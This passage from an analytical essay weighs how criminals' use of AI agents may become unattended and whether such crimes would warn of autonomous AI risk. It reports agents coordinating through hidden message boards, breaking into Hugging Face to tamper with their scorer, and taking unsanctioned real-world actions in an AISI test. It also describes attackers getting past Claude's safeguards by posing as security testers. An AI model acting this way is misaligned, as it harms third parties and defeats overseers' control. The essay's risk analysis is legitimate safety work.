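| Extorting a large company | $500,000 | $5,000 | Easily |

The risk of arrest can change these answers. Suppose the criminal values avoiding arrest at $1 million, and personally overseeing an attack raises the chance of arrest by one in 10,000. That costs $100 per victim, which cancels the gain from the small firm but makes little difference with the large company. If oversight lowers the risk by the same amount, because the person removes dangerous targets, it is worth $100 per victim even when the prize is a $20 key. The argument that people will stop overseeing low-value crimes first therefore assumes that these crimes seldom lead to arrests, which is plausible for single stolen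 keys but less so for an operation that steals thousands of them.

Competition could also lead criminals to stop involving people. If many agents look for the same weak companies, each criminal may get paid less often and in smaller amounts. Human attention that was worth paying $50 for when victims paid $10,000 would no longer be worth it when they paid $3,000.

### Different crimes, different dates

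The reasons on each side affect different milestones.

| Milestone | Reasons to expect it sooner | Reasons to expect it later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unattended intrusion | Races against rivals, too many victims to supervise | Noise, where defenders are watching |
| 2. Agent chooses victims | Scale, and beginners with no particular target in mind | Fear of a victim who brings the police |
| 3. Agent chooses the crime, damage or demand | Operators who lack the skill to specify it | Mistakes that make the ransom uncollectable |
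| 4. Operation supplies itself | Stolen AI access, and the wish to avoid being traced | Laundering, and partners who might cheat |
| 5. Operation continues without its operator | Mostly a by-product of milestone 4 | Criminals want to control and spend the money |
| 6. Crime that nobody wanted | Little connection with criminals' profits | Little connection with criminals' profits |

Criminals have the least reason to seek milestone 5. Most want an operation that can run unattended overnight, but few gain anything from one that continues while they are in prison. Milestone 6 depends more on how developers and ordinary users handle their agents.

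Criminals will probably stop monitoring thefts of passwords and AI keys before other crimes. These thefts need no negotiation, the thief loses little if an attempt fails, and a stolen key can be used to run the AI for the next theft, as in the operation Amazon recorded. Criminals can still direct a theft they don't monitor, because a rule such as taking every key within reach determines the victims. Human direction weakens when the agents start deciding which of the thousands of accounts to exploit further, or how much damage to do along the way.

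Extortion of small businesses comes next, and its date is the hardest to estimate because small changes in price or risk could lead criminals to either keep or remove human operators. A criminal might let an agent choose among hundreds of small firms while requiring it to use a tested encryption program and a fixed ransom. That would meet milestone 2 but not milestone 3.

Targeted extortion of large companies could keep human operators for years longer. A ransom of hundreds of thousands of dollars easily pays for someone to study the victim, check the stolen data and negotiate. Large companies are also the most likely victims to have a security team watching for a noisy AI agent. Hughes and colleagues' evidence fits this order, since they found that AI made the most difference in high-volume schemes with little profit per victim.

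Google's forecast period for fully autonomous attacks ends in May 2027. If an agent robbed 10,000 badly protected websites by then, forecasters would still learn very little about when a criminal group will trust an agent to negotiate with a multinational.

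## Whether such crimes would warn of autonomous AI risk

If criminals stop supervising petty thefts first and large extortions last, AI agents will do many small harms before anyone trusts them with a big one. That order suggests a hopeful argument about a different danger, an AI system that causes a catastrophe although nobody asked it to. The argument has four premises:

1. While an operator directs a crime, the harm is little evidence of the AI's own tendencies.
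2. As operators become nominal, the harm becomes better evidence of those tendencies.
3. Operators will become nominal before any AI system can cause a catastrophe by itself.
4. People will notice the change and act on it.

If all four premises are true, crime will provide a series of warnings, each a little more serious than the last, while there is still time to respond. But the argument depends on all four, and if each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 41 per cent.

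### What a crime can reveal about a model

The premise about directed crimes follows almost directly from the idea of screening. If a person chose the victim, the method and the limits, a different model would probably have done the same harm. Such crimes can still show that a model is willing to obey criminals, as when it carries out an extortionist's orders. GTG-1002's operators chose their own targets, but they exposed a weakness in Claude's safeguards when they got its help by posing as security testers.

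The premise about nominal operators is weaker than it looks, because criminals choose their models. ARTEX users, for example, prefer DeepSeek's compliant models. A criminal can also retrain an open-weight model to remove any restraint it had. If such an agent then wipes a hospital's backups, the incident is evidence of what an unrestrained model can do, but much weaker evidence about the models everyone else uses.

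This objection also has limits. Hughes and colleagues found that most criminals who adopted AI used mainstream products, and thieves who steal a customer's API key get the same model as the customer. Criminals' agents may therefore be ordinary models.

A criminal's agent can also reveal only some kinds of tendency. An agent that destroys backups while pursuing a ransom is careless about harm, but people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe often worry more about systems that have their own aims and can hide them. *Preparing for a warning shot* associates the early version of this worry with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and describes it as a quick jump from "seems fine" to "we lose". Such a system would have no reason to reveal its aims while working for a petty extortionist, so crimes might teach people about careless agents without teaching them anything about this kind of system.

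According to the same essay, the prediction that there will be no warning looks weaker than it used to, partly because models keep changing and their abilities are uneven. A system that is very good at some things and poor at others might well misjudge when it is safe to act.

### How long the interval might be

Suppose a catastrophe requires tasks R times as long as those required for unattended crime. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every d months, they will reach the length needed for a catastrophe d × log₂ R months after the length needed for unattended crime.

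Criminals and the public would not have all of that time. The open-weight models that criminals can use are some months behind the best closed ones, and investigators need time to publish. The table allows six months for the lag and two for publication, about as long as Anthropic took to publish its findings on GTG-1002.

| How much longer a catastrophe's tasks are | Interval, doubling every 4.7 months | Interval, doubling every 8 months | Left after the first published crime |
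|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 16 months | 27 months | 8 to 19 months |
| 100 times | 31 months | 53 months | 23 to 45 months |
| 1,000 times | 47 months | 80 months | 39 to 72 months |

Nobody knows R, and a catastrophe may not have a length in hours. Whether one happened would also depend on how many copies of a system were running, what they could reach and who was watching. The table is useful only for comparing the interval with the time people need to respond. A commenter on *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022), an Effective Altruism Forum essay, wrote that activists normally expect to spend six to ten years on a significant law or reform. Only the slowest combination in the table leaves six years or more.

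Governments can act quickly when they want to. The American export-control order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models at short notice. A warning only eight months ahead could still be useful if officials had already drafted a similar order.

The order of events is a bigger problem for the premise than the arithmetic. Developers run capable models on their own test machines before criminals get them, so the first serious harm that nobody wanted might come from a laboratory. In 2026 a criminal case and a laboratory case came almost together. Clark published Sysdig's account of JADEPUFFER on 1 July, and ten days later OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

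### What observers would conclude

Even if crimes become good evidence about models, people still have to interpret them correctly. In the bystander example that introduced screening, the estimated probability that the model ignores limits rose from 10% to 62.5% after an incident in which nobody had approved the targets, but stayed at 10% when a human had approved each one.

Outsiders rarely know which of these happened. Suppose they think it 90% likely that a human approved each target. If the model ignores limits, the chance of an incident is 2% with approval and 30% without, so they should expect one with probability

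0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

For a model that respects limits the chance is still 2%. Their suspicion after the incident should be

(0.1 × 4.8%) / (0.1 × 4.8% + 0.9 × 2%) ≈ 21%.

Even if the operator was asleep throughout, the observers would still think the odds were about four to one that the model was fine. Their reasoning is sound, but it starts from the usual assumption that human criminals direct their crimes.

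The incident should also lower observers' probability that a human approved each target from 90% to about 79%, because unapproved agents cause a disproportionate share of such attacks. Observers who keep it at 90% end up with a suspicion of only 15%.

Such crimes are harder to interpret when criminals alter the models. Suppose the suspicion is about the model as its developer built it, and criminals remove the restraint from half the models they use. Suppose also that these altered models attack bystanders 30% of the time, whatever they were like before.

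| What observers believe | Chance of incident, original model respects limits | Chance of incident, original model ignores limits | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody approved, model unaltered | 2% | 30% | 62.5% |
| 90% likely that a human approved, model unaltered | 2% | 4.8% | 21% |
| Nobody approved, half of models altered | 16% | 30% | 17% |
| 90% likely that a human approved, half of models altered | 3.4% | 4.8% | 14% |

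With both doubts, a suspicion of 10% rises to 14%, which few people would call a warning.

Repeated attacks can strengthen the evidence. If three unrelated operators used the same unaltered model and all three campaigns hit a bystander, observers who started with an estimate of 10% should raise it to about 61%, even if they thought it 90% likely each time that someone had approved the attack. A complete log showing that nobody approved anything would justify the same increase after a single attack.

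But observers need to know how many campaigns there were. Three incidents in three campaigns would be alarming, but three in 150 is 2%, the rate a model that respects limits would produce. Nobody knows the total, because threat reports describe only the campaigns that investigators noticed, and investigators seldom notice quiet ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test had to solve hacking puzzles on isolated machines, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 puzzles, and some may have had no known solution. During training in May and June, agents had already found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. OpenAI accidentally wiped the messages while repairing a service the agents had overloaded. By 8 July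 the agents had set up a new message board.

Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a way to produce the right answer to any puzzle, so they no longer needed to break into anything. But the public paper describing the test had led them to expect that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and much of what they did afterwards was meant to make the cheating look legitimate. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted the solution to a particular puzzle, or access that the group could share.

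According to OpenAI, its own version of the scorer never checked how an agent had reached its answer. The agents broke into another company, but this did not improve their test scores.

Nobody asked for a crime, so human approval cannot explain it. OpenAI's staff did make choices that mattered, such as reducing the models' safeguards for the test and letting agents work on puzzles they might never solve, but they did not choose a victim. The company also traced part of the behaviour to training. During one training run, the model that later committed the crime probed the systems around it more and more often, and the training reinforced this. This is about as direct as evidence of a model's own tendencies gets outside a controlled experiment.

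Agents with those tendencies still made different choices. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another, quoted in comments on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, decided that the activity was malicious and that it should stay out of it.

The investigation had serious limits. METR and Redwood could examine only one week, although the trouble had started in May and continued inside OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. They could not test how the main model would have behaved in a slightly different set-up, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, including one that had itself produced about 5 per cent of the activity. One of these models did not make clear how deceptive an agent had been. The reading used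 about $400,000 worth of computing at public prices. A police force with a seized laptop would have neither that budget nor, in most cases, the agents' full reasoning.

For several days, outsiders did not know whether human attackers were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous system of AI agents had driven it from end to end. Early coverage still assumed a human operator, which was reasonable but wrong. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company did not know whether "the attackers" had used a hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

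The default assumption lasted five days because a company checked its own logs and admitted its role. If an individual had run the same agents privately on an open-weight model and kept quiet, the assumption might have lasted indefinitely.

### 122 test runs

Later in July, agents also went beyond their task in an evaluation at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI ran the evaluation, a cyber security challenge, 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with its safeguards against hacking switched off, took the other two. AISI declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering it.

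In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, according to AISI's account, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes. The attempts failed. AISI's technical paper, quoted on the software developer Willison's blog, cautions that nobody is sure how far the model realised it was dealing with real people. If the agent thought it was in a simulation, its actions would not show indifference to anyone.

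Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. A criminal's agent told to make money could likewise do so in a way the criminal never intended.

AISI's numbers are useful because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. Something went wrong in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, a rate that threat reports can't supply. The test is also close to the comparison needed for screening, since several models had the same kind of task and one of them, Mythos 5, took nearly all the unsanctioned actions. However, AISI's summary doesn't give the number of runs for each model. If Mythos 5 had most of the runs, it would have had most of the incidents even if it were no worse than the others.

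### Two incidents and two responses

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It locked away the main model, delayed training runs for its most advanced models, isolated its test machines more strictly and used more computing power to monitor what agents write while they reason. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that OpenAI delayed the launch of its newest model at the end of September over safety concerns.

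The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. An anonymous source cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* said the agency had taken early steps before OpenAI's July disclosure, which would mean the break-in was not the only cause. The FTC later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

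A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says OpenAI had released the experimental model. OpenAI says the model was internal and never meant for the public, so even officials who were paying attention could get basic facts wrong.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court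 has tested the allegations yet.

JADEPUFFER got a quieter reception. Scholes told defenders that the takeaway was "the same as always" and that the fundamentals still mattered. Assured (2026) advised organisations to prove that they could recover from an attack under realistic conditions. It also reported that on 7 July the NCSC had announced plans for a "Cyber Shield" that would use AI agents to protect critical systems. The announcement came six days after Sysdig's report, too soon for the report to have prompted it. In October, the security vendor Brandefense (2026) was still pointing out that the story rested on a single company's research and that no government agency or independent authority had confirmed it.

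| | JADEPUFFER, first attack | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted a crime | The operator | Nobody, as far as anyone has found |
| What investigators could read | The agent's actions, but not its instructions | Instructions, actions and written reasoning |
| Who checked the account | No independent authority | Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, within limits |
| Who took the blame | An unknown criminal | OpenAI |
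| What followed | Advice on security basics and recovery | A model locked away, training delayed, subpoenas and lawsuits |

The other rows of the table suggest reasons people might have responded besides the fact that nobody wanted the crime. OpenAI is rich, famous and within reach of a Californian court, and it published its agents' thoughts. None of this would be true of a criminal with a nominal role in an extortion. Such a crime would probably match JADEPUFFER in every row except the first, and it would appear to match there too to anyone who had not seen the instructions.

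People who see a crime that looks like ordinary extortion learn only that AI agents are powerful. The obvious remedy is then to use more AI agents for defense, as the NCSC plans. If people learned that agents do harm on their own initiative, they would have a reason to be careful about deploying agents at all.

### Blame and its uses

Bonta rejected the idea that an AI had gone rogue. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him dismissing "science fiction fantasies" and blaming an internal culture that put growth before safety. Speaking more generally at an event in September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

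Ferguson's rule suits most of the crimes in this field. It fits the Hugging Face case badly, because nobody had told the tool to do what it did. It would misleadingly appear to fit a crime with only a nominal operator, because somebody gave an order, even though the order didn't determine who was harmed.

Blaming people can still lead to a useful response. Bonta's lawsuit blames OpenAI for the break-in, and if it succeeded, it would force the company to contain its agents better. Ferguson has himself suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause. National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* explains that the law cannot punish software, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies behind it. It raises the possibility of strict liability, under which a company pays for harm its product causes even if nobody proves the company was careless. The article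 warns that courts would first have to decide whether an agent is a product.

For the argument about warning shots, whom people blame for a crime matters more than whether they use the word "misalignment". Blaming the developer can lead to changes in the model, whereas blaming the criminal leads to an arrest and leaves the model unchanged.

### When incidents repeat

Repeated incidents can make people more alarmed or merely used to them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says a team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI's staff could read the agents' reasoning, so they were far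 better placed to recognize the warning signs than anyone investigating a ransomware attack.

Smaller incidents continued after the Hugging Face break-in. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes California's allegation that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for about two hours before anyone intervened. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the practitioners' site SANS Internet Storm Center, states that "the AI angle doesn't change the fix" and already presented the break-in as a lesson in limiting credentials and isolating code.

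According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of those cases public. These were not necessarily successful attacks, but the state uses the earlier incidents to argue that the famous one was part of a pattern. Incidents that had little effect when they happened became useful evidence once someone counted them. Nobody keeps a comparable count of how often criminals' agents exceed their instructions.

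### Whether a warning changes policy

Soares doubts that even an unmistakable warning would move governments much, and his main evidence is COVID-19. He had hoped the pandemic would at least lead to a ban on gain-of-function research, which alters viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Governments fund much of that work, and he thinks only a few researchers are keen on it. He argues that if tens of millions of deaths could not get governments to coordinate on that research, they will not coordinate on AI, where the economic incentives to continue are enormous and the case for expecting catastrophe is harder to follow.

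He considers whether the failure shows little about governments because their advisers were too junior, so that better-placed advisers might succeed next time. He is sceptical about that as well.

Several readers objected that Soares had chosen one bad example. One of them listed cases in which governments took strong action, including the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of computer systems before the year 2000, and the US Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped secure the former Soviet Union's weapons. The same reader suggested that sudden harm, a threat to the decision-makers themselves, a good political story, influential advisers, and existing options each make action likelier. A defender of Soares answered that all those problems were easier than AI.

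Criminal attacks score quite well on the reader's list. A ransomware attack on a hospital or a fuel pipeline is sudden, and politicians can picture themselves as victims. The problem is that governments can already respond to criminals with arrests, sanctions and server seizures. They are likely to use these tools, none of which changes how a model behaves.

Another reader thought that a warning might instead persuade AI companies to slow down without any change in policy, and later events have supported this view better than most of the discussion. A third cited a prediction market that gave a 7 per cent chance that some prominent event would lead mainstream AI researchers to take the risk more seriously by 2028. That figure looks low given OpenAI's delays and the call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a slower pace so that safety could catch up. But both companies had incidents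 of their own to explain, and few AI developers would be as embarrassed by a stranger's use of AI for extortion.

Whether people see an event as a warning also depends on what they already believe. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore writes that her own alarm at a talking computer came from years of earlier thought, and that past warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. A reader's comment on the essay quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible has happened yet, so people who prefer to see a minor fault can do so.

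*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a convincing warning shot as a model very clearly subverting security measures in a way that only misalignment and an attempt to escape could explain. It suggests that weaker signs, such as a model occasionally writing insecure code, would do little. A crime with a nominal human operator belongs with the weaker signs, however much damage it does, because people could always attribute it to the operator's greed.

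Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Better records would shorten the wait for evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the "motives" behind the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The request does not cover criminals, but police sometimes seize an agent's instructions and logs when they arrest its operator, and they could publish enough of them to show which choices a person had made.
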